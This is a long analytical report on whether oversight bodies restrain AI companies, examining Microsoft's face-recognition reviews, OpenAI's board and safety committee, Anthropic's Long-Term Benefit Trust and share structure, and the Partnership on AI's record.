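Microsoft's training unit also mentions roadside checks and a prison, so it may describe the same customer. If it does, Microsoft has given two versions of how the deal ended. In its 2023 paper, Microsoft wrote that it had turned the deal down. According to the training unit, Microsoft explained its concerns and the customer decided not to pursue roadside checks. The difference matters because a company gives up less by discouraging a hesitant buyer than by refusing a determined one. Outsiders cannot ask the buyer, because Microsoft declined to name any of the customers it had rejected.

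Microsoft refused the deal more than a year before it stopped selling the technology to American police. It had not yet ruled out police sales in general, so the review seems to have changed the outcome of this deal. However, Smith's 2019 account did not mention a committee, and Microsoft credited the sensitive-uses process only later.

Microsoft's general ban has a more obvious outside cause. Vanian (2020), in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*, reported that IBM abandoned face recognition in the second week of June 2020 and that Amazon announced a one-year pause that Wednesday. Microsoft followed a day after Amazon, promising not to sell the technology to US police departments until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights". Internal committees at three competitors are unlikely to have independently reached similar decisions within days of each other.

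Nearly six years later, the ban was still in force. Customers who set up Microsoft's face service must confirm that it will not be used by or for an American police department. A July 2025 version of Microsoft's *AI code of conduct* also forbids face recognition by or for state and local police in the United States. That clause does not cover police in other countries, such as the Canadian force that tested Axon's cameras, but another clause forbids identifying people in real time without their valid consent.

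The rule probably lasted because Microsoft wrote it into its contracts and sign-up process. A new sales manager cannot quietly drop such a rule, and outsiders can check whether the wording has changed. Microsoft has done something similar with other uses of face recognition. In *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, the company announced in 2022 that new customers would have to apply for access and that existing customers had a year to do the same. Microsoft attributes its limited-access policy to the sensitive-uses process, which suggests that reviews of individual deals can produce lasting rules.

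#### IBM's refusal

The order of events at IBM is unclear. Reuters reported that the company withdrew from face recognition six months after the board refused a request for fever and mask checks. But IBM announced its withdrawal in June 2020, and six months earlier the pandemic that would have prompted such a request had not begun. Either the gap was shorter, or Reuters was referring to a later stage of the withdrawal.

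A shorter gap would make it more likely that IBM's executives were already reconsidering the whole business when the board refused the client.

#### The growing role of law

Some of the rules that internal reviewers enforce are now law. The first prohibitions in the European Union's AI Act took effect in February 2025 and covered practices such as social scoring (rating people on their behaviour). Microsoft checked its existing systems against the new rules, changed its contracts and added screening questions to its teams' review tool. A reviewer who stops a prohibited project in Europe is applying the law, however the company describes the decision. The American police ban is different, because Microsoft says it is waiting for a law that does not yet exist.

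### What staff accounts can establish

Reuters named four company sources: Montgomery at IBM, Natasha Crampton at Microsoft, and Tracy Pizzo Frey and Jen Gennai at Google. All four led or helped to run the work they described and knew its details. Some of what they disclosed was awkward for their employers, such as that Google had been selling an emotion-reading service for years before anyone reviewed it.

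Such interviews are reasonable evidence that a refusal happened, but much weaker evidence of how often committees refuse, because interviewees could choose which cases to mention. They also leave out anyone with a reason to tell the story differently. A salesperson might recall that the client was about to withdraw anyway, while an engineer might remember warning the committee about a product it approved.

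Interviewing more ethics managers would not solve this problem, because people who do the same job at similar companies may all overestimate their influence, or may all complain about a lack of it, and either pattern could look like strong agreement. Researchers could get a better check by following a set of projects from submission to release and asking the product team, the reviewers and the customer about each one. They would need the companies' records to choose the projects, since otherwise the companies would choose them.

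Former employees can speak more freely, but they are not a random sample. Those who left after a dispute have more reason to describe a failure than colleagues who stayed because their advice was taken seriously.

### How secure ethics staff are

Schuett and colleagues warned that insiders who argue for something unwelcome have little protection. Google became a test case within months of Lemonaid's vote on lending, when its two leading AI ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, left the company. ZDNet's *Ethics of AI* describes the reaction to Google's treatment of them. Some employees resigned, including Samy Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who had helped to recruit Gebru. A petition gathered signatures from 2,695 Google staff and 4,302 other people. Two academics withdrew from a Google conference on robot safety, and a third said his laboratory would stop applying for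 Google funding.

Gebru and Mitchell were researchers, and their departures do not show that Google punished anyone for vetoing a product. But a committee member who saw them leave might reasonably have become more cautious about opposing an important launch. If so, the effect would be almost impossible to detect, because the committee's records would just contain fewer objections.

Companies can also remove whole teams. Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, reported the cuts in March 2023, on the day technology leaders publicly called for a pause in AI development. However, the total number of Microsoft employees working on responsible AI grew that year. Microsoft counted nearly 350 in May, and Nguyen (2024), in *Microsoft says it released 30 responsible AI tools in the past year*, reported that the number had passed 400 by the end of 2023.

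Both reports can be true. Only a little over a third of the 350 worked on responsible AI full-time, so Microsoft could close a specialist team and still increase the total by giving more people part-time duties. A part-time Champ inside a product group may spot problems that a central team would miss, but has to keep working with the colleagues whose project is under review.

The Sensitive Uses team survived the cuts, and its caseload has almost tripled since then. Whether it can examine each case as carefully depends on how many full-time reviewers it has gained. Microsoft has automated part of the work for generative AI products. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software assigns the project to a set of requirements. This could give experts more time for difficult cases, but a wrong answer could also let a risky product through. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to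 catch such mistakes.

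## Bodies with formal power over the company: Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft's executives can overrule its reviewers, and OpenAI was free to ignore its well-being council. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have also created bodies with powers that bind the company, at least on paper. If companies disregard advice simply because they can, these bodies should have a better record of restraining them.

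These bodies hold two kinds of power. Meta's Oversight Board and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can decide specific questions, such as whether a post stays online or a model is released. OpenAI's nonprofit parent and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose company directors, who supervise the executives making product decisions. Choosing directors affects everything the company does but is a slow way to stop a release.

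### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta must comply with the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts. A trust pays for the board, which gives it some protection if Meta dislikes what it does. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general rules, and Meta must respond to these recommendations but may reject them.

The board used both powers in a February 2024 case. Someone had edited genuine footage of President Biden so that he seemed to touch his adult granddaughter inappropriately. Meta had left the video online, and the board upheld that decision because Meta's rule on manipulated media covered only AI-made videos in which people appeared to say things they had never said. The board also advised Meta to rethink the rule and to label altered media more often instead of removing it. In April, Meta announced it would label a much wider range of AI-generated content.

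The binding ruling left one video in place, while the advice probably helped change how Meta treats AI content for all its users. Meta had other reasons to act, including the 2024 US election. Neither outcome counts as restraint, because labelling users' posts does not limit any AI system that Meta itself releases.

Meta's compliance with rulings on single posts is also a weak test of binding power, because restoring or deleting one post requires almost no sacrifice from the company. Complying with an order to cancel a new model would require far more.

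### OpenAI's nonprofit board and November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had much greater power. Until 2025 its directors controlled the commercial business as a subsidiary, and they could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the staff revolt and heavy investor pressure that followed, and Altman's return four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

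The directors had the legal authority to remove Altman, but they could not make anyone work for his successor. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. If they had left, the board would have kept OpenAI's name and legal documents, while the people who built its models continued their work outside the nonprofit's control.

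A chemical company could escape its trade association by resigning. OpenAI's employees similarly threatened their board with resignation, and the threat was credible because a rich company was ready to hire them. The board would have been stronger with the staff's support. Employees can also push a company towards restraint, as Google's did in 2018 when they protested against the Maven contract.

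When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, they took no public position on a particular product, so the answer to the first of the four questions is no. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, prompted the dismissal, although Gioino reports that safety was part of the reason. Former board members have since testified that Altman misled them. If he did, the board also lacked reliable information, and more legal authority would not have fixed that.

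#### The Ben & Jerry's comparison

Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter think boards like this one can damage the cause they exist to protect. Their main example, as Gioino describes it, is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission.

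In 2021 those directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven American states sold pension-fund holdings worth almost $1 billion. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice-cream business.

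Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors distrusted Altman, but he is still in charge, while the directors who cared about safety and several leading safety researchers have gone. This is a fair description of who won, but it is harder to establish whether OpenAI became less safe. Some of those researchers might have left anyway, and nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done if the board had never acted.

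The argument also relies on very few cases. Gioino counts only three companies that have ever given such guardians power over investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's guardians have not yet had a comparable public conflict with the company.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The nonprofit's directors could change who ran OpenAI. The Safety and Security Committee, together with the full board, could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns. The Decoder reported that managers would brief the committee on safety evaluations of major models. In 2024, OpenAI made Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, the committee's chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive.

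The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The committee sits within the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which received a 26% stake in the corporation and the right to appoint and remove every director.

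A memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general sets out the committee's authority. According to Stokel-Walker, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Unlike Meta's board, it therefore has binding power over AI models.

The state's involvement makes the arrangement harder to undo than an ordinary ethics board, because OpenAI would presumably have to go back to the attorneys general to weaken these terms. Fried thinks OpenAI might do that if the structure lowered its share price in a public offering.

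The committee can also consider a broad range of subjects. In an interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said that it dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", and the article gives a chatbot that harms people's mental health as an example. On that description, the committee could have halted ChatGPT's adult mode, which the well-being council could only oppose, but there is no sign that the committee did so.

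#### How independent it is

Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, thinks the 2025 settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, and she told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

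OpenAI has taken some steps to reduce this conflict. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. Fried is not convinced that the directors are any more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023. He told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board and that it would probably do nothing drastic in the near term. He thinks a structure like this has to work for decades, under directors who are not yet known.

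At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. If the committee disagrees, it has to reverse that decision. If every release needed the committee's approval, it could block one by withholding its signature, which takes less nerve than overruling the chief executive.

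#### The Astra models

OpenAI has held back at least two models over safety concerns since the committee gained its new authority. In August 2026 the company slowed work on a model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the company as saying that, after internal tests, it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a safety policy dating from 2023, required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards.

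OpenAI's *Path to Astra* followed on 1 September. The company had concluded that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. Astra was the first model that OpenAI had placed in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity.

The delay was probably short. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists Astra's quality among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, so customers must have been using Astra by about the end of September. A short delay does not count against OpenAI if the safeguards were ready, since its policy called for waiting only until they were.

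It is much less clear that the committee caused the delay. OpenAI pointed to its written policy, which leaves the decision to the chief executive. The committee may have pressed for caution, and Altman may have been more cautious because he knew it could overrule him. But OpenAI also had its own good reasons to avoid releasing a powerful hacking tool, including legal liability and the reaction of the US government, which it informed of the delay.

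In late September OpenAI stopped a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Smith (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*, on the conservative site RedState, that the company had scrapped the model. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* instead describes a halt, which could be temporary. Neither attributes the decision to the committee. OpenAI therefore restrained itself at least twice in two months, but there is no public evidence that the committee has ever used its power to stop a release against management's wishes.

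The power may still be useful. An effective veto may never appear in the record, because managers drop whatever they expect the committee to refuse. But the record would look the same if nobody feared the veto. The committee's minutes might show whether it influences managers, but Aprill points out that companies like OpenAI don't have to publish much about how they govern themselves.

#### What the committee gets to hear

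A committee that relies on managers' briefings also needs employees who will tell it what the managers leave out. The week after OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety and alignment staff, they appealed to the committee and two other oversight groups in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the dismissals, and the way the company talked about them, had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts as they used to.

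Their letter gives one side of an employment dispute, and they acknowledge that other versions are circulating. They deny being the source of a leak to the press. Still, two of them had helped investigate a security incident involving OpenAI's models, and one had helped write the company's safety strategy. If people in such jobs stop talking, the committee might not know when to use its powers under the memorandum.

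### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and had set up a check on their own company before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an explanation by the company's outside lawyers published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presents the Trust as Anthropic's main addition to that legal form.

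The Trust has five seats. Anthropic says it wants trustees who know about public policy, national security, socially minded business and the safety of AI. The Trust's rules aim to prevent them from having a financial stake in the company. The Trust owns a special class of stock, Class T, that pays nothing but elects directors. The number of directors it elects rose in stages and is now four of the board's seven.

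Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but the founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

#### How the Trust could stop a release

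If the trustees believed that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could not order it to stop. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the company's stock-market filing explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. They could advise the executives in private or urge the directors they had elected to intervene, with four of seven votes making a simple majority. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them with people who agreed.

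All this takes time, but a company can release a model in a day. Frazier had also seen no explicit rule that the board, rather than the executives, decides whether to release a dangerous model.

In early October 2026 the Trust did not have a working majority on Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026), found that one of the four seats the Trust fills had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors whom the Trust had elected and three whom it had not, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. The trustees had left the seat empty for more than four months, which suggests that they did not expect to need the extra vote soon.

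The company does have to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The analyst guesses that this gives the Trust time to act through its directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions, which may refer to this arrangement.

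#### What changed when the company went public

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed in October, divides control among five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One vote a share, never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
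| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the three directors whom the Trust does not elect. The founders therefore control three seats and the Trust controls four. If most of the founders cannot agree, their special share follows the public's votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders' share disappears once there have been fewer than three of them at Anthropic for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date.

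Outside investors therefore have very little say. Anthropic warned them that its structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests. Shareholders who dislike a cautious decision cannot vote the directors out, which removes one of the pressures that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. The other pressure remains, because Anthropic's engineers could still leave for a rival.

#### Who can overrule the Trust

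The most disputed question about the Trust is who can abolish it. In 2023 Anthropic's lawyers explained that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, which they called a failsafe. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the worry that investors might be able to abolish the Trust as soon as it did something they disliked.

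The company's charter seems to protect the Trust better than this implies. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier version of the charter, concluded that Anthropic could not take away the Trust's powers while the Trust still held its special stock. The analyst who examined the September 2026 version also found no provision letting other shareholders override the Trust. Any such provision must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

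Fried regards the failsafe as a strength. He told Gioino in June, before the founders' share existed, that guardians who know investors can remove them will push the company in their preferred direction but "can't go too far". He said Ben & Jerry's directors went too far because nobody could easily remove them. However, a Trust that backs down whenever investors seriously object would restrain Anthropic only when investors had fairly little to lose.

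Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The founders also have 50.1% of the general vote, so no majority is possible without them unless they disagree among themselves. The executives whom the Trust is supposed to constrain may therefore be the people best placed to remove that constraint. They might use that position to protect Anthropic's mission from a misguided Trust, as their supporters would hope, but it makes the Trust a weaker check on them.

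#### The cases for and against

Defenders of Anthropic's structure point out that ordinary company law can force directors to put shareholders first. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter, which was so high that the directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation can consider more than the price. The Trust, whose members have no shares to protect, chooses most of Anthropic's directors.

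The structure is also difficult to change because any amendment needs agreement from several groups. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will serve staggered three-year terms once the founders' special share is gone. A hostile buyer would then find it harder to replace them all at once. Someone who acquired the Trust's stock without sharing its aims would still face directors bound by the company's public purpose.

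Critics reply that being allowed to put safety before profit does not oblige a company to do so. Scholars told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to humanity. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when providing that benefit is costly, for example when competitors, including Chinese developers, offer models with fewer restrictions.

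Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. The four trustees in October 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, head of a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None is known mainly for work on AI safety. Anthropic could answer that it already employs many safety researchers and needs outsiders for their judgement and independence.

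Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the Trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests he was lenient as a trustee, but rules against owning shares do less to protect trustees' independence if a trustee can hope for a senior job at the company.

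#### Decisions that came from the Trust

The decisions that can be traced to the Trust are appointments. In April 2026 it put Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on Anthropic's board. Anthropic emphasised that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. By October he and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, made up the board's safety and risk committee. Liddell also appears to hold a board seat that the Trust fills, so both committee members probably owe their positions to it.

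Through those two directors, the Trust could influence a release without public confrontation. It is not known whether it has done so. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which reprints a Reuters article, gives two examples of the company's caution and credits neither to the Trust. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at cybersecurity tasks, and wrote in its prospectus that it had chosen not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety.

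The decision about image and video tools freed scarce computing power for products that Anthropic does sell. The limit on Mythos Preview is more likely to be a case of restraint, because the model existed and Anthropic could have sold it more widely. Even so, the founders say they started the company to build AI cautiously, and they might have set the same limit without the Trust.

The Trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees also advise the company on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks, but they do not routinely publish that advice, so outsiders cannot compare it with what the company did for any of its models. Outsiders could make that comparison at Axon, whose board had no power to appoint anyone but published reports that included its recommendations.

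## The Partnership on AI

Axon's board and Anthropic's Trust each cover one company, so neither can restrain a less careful competitor. An association of rivals can at least try, and the Partnership on AI has had ten years to do so. Its members include most of the largest American technology companies.

### Founders, money and membership

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on 28 September 2016 as a non-profit that would recommend best practices for AI and help the public understand it. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, thought the companies were at least partly trying to calm public fears. The companies said the Partnership did "not intend to lobby government".

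Apple joined early enough that the Partnership now counts it as a founder. The Partnership started slowly. Terah Lyons, its first executive director, told VentureBeat in 2019 that six fierce competitors had to agree on a memorandum of understanding before they could bring anyone else in.

The six companies paid for the early years with multi-year grants. Companies that join now must contribute annually, while charities and universities do not have to. In 2025 companies provided 53% of the revenue and philanthropic funders 47%, according to the Partnership on AI. Most company money goes into the general budget, which makes it harder for a member to pay for a favourable report, though a company could still threaten to stop contributing.

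Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* describes a board with equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits. The directors approve the overall strategy but do not decide what individual reports conclude. Partnership on AI's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board* describes a later change that opened the company seats to firms other than the founders, with a planned board of 18 directors. These rules give the staff some freedom to write things that a founder dislikes, but no power over what the founder does.

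Organisations apply to the board for approval to join. Partnership on AI's *Tenets* sets out eight principles that members "believe in and endeavor to uphold". One commits them to opposing AI that would violate human rights or international conventions. Each member decides for itself what this commitment requires, and no one checks whether it complies, which makes the commitment less demanding.

The Partnership publishes no procedure for investigating, penalising or expelling a member, though its bylaws may allow the board to remove an organisation it has admitted. Quartz describes its recommendations as non-binding. Even the weakest association in the worked example had some chance of catching a violation, but the Partnership doesn't inspect its members. One of its staff has written that it is "not positioned to audit AI practitioners".

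Lyons offered a different theory of how the Partnership would work. Companies would feel compelled to follow standards they had helped write, and their engineers would hear criticism they rarely heard at work. Some scholars had similar hopes for peer pressure in the chemical industry. But the Partnership holds its discussions under the Chatham House Rule, which bars participants from attributing what they hear to a particular company. Although the rule probably makes people more candid, it keeps customers and journalists from learning which member is lagging.

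### The 2019 report on bail algorithms

The Partnership published its first research report in April 2019, two and a half years after its launch. It examined software that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Judges use these estimates when deciding whom to jail before trial. California had passed a law, S.B. 10, that would replace cash bail with a system relying on such tools.

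Staff and 30 to 40 partner organisations drew up ten requirements for using the tools responsibly, including independent review of the data and a clear statement of how uncertain each prediction is. They found that most of the requirements were not being met. Alice Xiang, a researcher at the Partnership, told VentureBeat that no available tool met the standard.

According to the Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, nearly all the experts consulted agreed that current tools were not ready to help detain anyone without an individual hearing. They disagreed about whether any future tool could be. They also wanted legislators to compare the tools with other reforms of the justice system, which is a harder test than comparing them with judges' current decisions.

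Although the report took a clear position on a controversial technology, Microsoft was the only large technology company to associate itself publicly with it. When Quartz asked the other founders whether they supported the report, DeepMind, Google and IBM declined to explain why they were not doing so publicly. The report carries a warning against reading it as the view of any particular member. A company could therefore belong to an association that condemned these tools and still work on them without the public knowing.

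No member is known to have changed a deployment. The recommendations were for courts and legislators, and none of the Partnership's major companies sold software for pretrial decisions. IBM had tested document-analysis software in an Ohio juvenile court and was working on predictive policing, but neither project was for bail decisions.

The requirements also allowed the tools' supporters to keep recommending their use. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that had helped to introduce pretrial risk assessments, responded within days. Its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019) agreed with the report's principles but continued to recommend assessments that researchers had validated.

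In 2020 the Partnership went further and opposed a named product, PATTERN, which the federal Bureau of Prisons was using to help choose prisoners for early release during the pandemic. That satisfies the first of the four questions, but the Bureau is a government agency, so even complete success would not have restrained a member.

### Face recognition

Face recognition was a better test because two members, Amazon and Microsoft, were among its best-known suppliers. Other members, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), were campaigning for governments to ban it.

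On 19 February 2020 the Partnership published an explanatory paper on facial recognition, with an interactive graphic. *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems* (Partnership on AI, 2020) describes the aim as giving policymakers, journalists and the public a shared language. The paper itself (Partnership on AI, 2020) defines the different systems, explains how they work and lists questions policymakers could ask about them. The Partnership took no position on whether anyone should use the technology.

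Such a paper can help legislators, who may ban the wrong thing if they confuse finding a face in a video with identifying the person. But no supplier had to change a product because of it, and the Partnership had not asked for the limits that IBM, Amazon and Microsoft put on their face-recognition businesses that June.

Lyons told VentureBeat that the Partnership chose its subjects case by case, according to where it could have the most impact, and that it was trying to find agreement among members who disagreed profoundly. Both reasons are credible, but they also suggest that the Partnership will tend to be quiet when its members have the most to lose, since a company with a valuable product has more reason to withhold agreement.

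According to the Partnership on AI's *How We Work*, staff deciding whether to start a project consider whether partners are committed to the work, for example by funding it, and whether partners might adopt the recommendations. These criteria help a small non-profit avoid wasting time on advice that nobody will follow, but a proposal to abandon a profitable product would do badly on both.

### Access Now and Baidu leave

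Access Now, an international digital-rights group, had welcomed the face-recognition paper while calling for "red lines" around some uses of the technology. It resigned in October 2020, after about a year as a member. In a letter to the Partnership's leaders, Access Now said it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". It also complained that civil-society groups' role was shrinking and that companies did not consult them systematically.

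This testimony comes from a former member, but it has limits. Access Now wanted a ban on face recognition that enables mass surveillance, and it acknowledged that the Partnership's work could not match its own position. It might therefore have left even if companies were making smaller changes. It had also been a member for only a year and might not have heard if a company quietly dropped a product.

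The Partnership did not name such a product in its reply. Lyons said that companies had made "incremental choices" because of their membership, and she expected more results over the following year. The example she named was Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a contest to detect deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings), but entering a contest does not change a deployment. She also said that work on fairness had influenced how companies dealt with the problem internally, but she declined to identify the companies.

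Baidu's departure had less to do with ethics. The search company was the Partnership's first member from China, and Lyons had welcomed it, saying that any discussion of AI's future without China was incomplete. IndiaAI reports that Baidu later left, citing financial constraints, at a time of growing tension between China and the United States. Baidu said it was discussing a renewal, but Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* does not list it as a partner.

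The company in the worked example left to keep a valuable product, but nothing suggests that Baidu did. If Baidu's explanation was true, the membership fee was a greater burden on it than the norms were.

Several other well-known campaign groups have left. VentureBeat named Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch as members in 2019 or 2020, and none of them is on the 2025 list. They may have left for lack of money or time, but the Partnership has lost some of the members most likely to demand restraint. The ACLU is still on the list, as are OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Anthropic is not, so one of the leading frontier companies has not made even the Partnership's general promises.

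### Did the Partnership help companies resist regulation?

Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, itself a member of the Partnership, made a more serious charge. In *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019), Ochigame argued that technology companies promoted AI ethics as part of a lobbying strategy. In this account, companies could accept voluntary principles, or mild laws requiring technical adjustments, but opposed laws that would restrict or ban a product. Ethics discussions focused on making software fairer therefore suited them well.

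Ochigame's evidence about the Partnership comes from an earlier stage of the bail project. In November 2018, Partnership staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement for the Judicial Council of California, saying there was "room to impact this legislation". Ochigame and three colleagues objected that the draft treated the tools' bias as a technical fault that better data could fix. Their research had led them to oppose the tools altogether, because records of arrests and convictions reflect how the police have treated different groups.

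The staff responded by adding that many experts thought nobody should be detained based on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame considered this a meek concession, and an easy one for companies that did not sell the tools.

Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, privately shared some of these doubts. When a financier suggested regulating search and social-media companies through a body modelled on FINRA, Ito replied that the Partnership's experience made him wary of self-regulation, because "they water down stuff we try to say". Ochigame also describes a meeting at which Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", although they said their original intentions had been better. Neither man responded to The Intercept's requests for comment.

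The emails are good evidence that the Partnership softened what some of its academic members wanted to say, but weaker evidence that it resisted binding law. S.B. 10 would have expanded the use of algorithms, so a statement demanding minimum standards might have made it stricter. Microsoft lobbied on its own behalf for milder rules on face recognition in Washington state, and the Partnership's silence on the subject did not stop the ACLU from campaigning for bans.

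One of Ochigame's colleagues made a narrower criticism that is easier to defend, which was that the non-profit members lent the companies legitimacy without having any power in the Partnership. They did have some power, because they held half of the board seats, but those seats gave them influence over the Partnership's strategy and none over the companies' products. Lyons admitted that people might see the Partnership as a "fig leaf for industry", and asked them to judge it by its work.

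### Synthetic media

The Partnership later became more willing to name companies. In 2023 it launched a framework of responsible practices for synthetic media (images, sound and video made or altered with AI), with ten organisations as initial supporters. The Partnership on AI (2025) reported that it had published 16 case studies during 2024, covering companies such as Adobe and OpenAI and broadcasters such as the BBC. Google and two civil-society groups contributed to a final round.

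Anyone can see which companies took part, whereas the bail report concealed its contributors. If a company publicly describes how it labels AI-generated pictures, journalists can check a year later whether it still labels them that way.

The case studies are less useful for learning why a company acted. Supporters submitted their own accounts, and a company is unlikely to volunteer a case in which it ignored the framework. Companies also faced other strong pressures. For example, Meta expanded its labelling of AI-generated content in 2024 after advice from its Oversight Board, so the framework was at most one influence.

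The Partnership also takes some credit for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose technical standard lets software attach a record of origin to a picture or video. The Partnership traces the idea to conversations between members at a 2019 meeting. Bringing together engineers who then build something useful is an achievement for an association, but the standard gave companies a feature they had commercial reasons to want.

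### Foundation models and agents

In 2023, the Partnership released guidance on safely deploying foundation models, which are large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. By then, the frontier companies also had a separate association, the Frontier Model Forum. In 2025, the Partnership followed up with a progress report on how developers document their models' effects after release.

The Partnership's timeline lists no release that a member delayed or changed because of the guidance. The nearest example is from 2022, before the guidance existed, when Meta cited the Partnership's earlier advice on publishing AI research responsibly in releasing a language model called OPT-175B. Meta took some account of the Partnership's work, but it released the model, and the citation does not establish what Meta would have done without the advice.

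In 2025 the Partnership turned to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It published three reports, one each on detecting agents' failures as they happen, international governance, and how policymakers should prepare. Real-time detection is useful because an agent can make a damaging purchase or delete a file before anyone reads its log. The Partnership presents the reports as help for technologists and policymakers, and does not claim that they changed any member's agent.

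### Influence on outsiders

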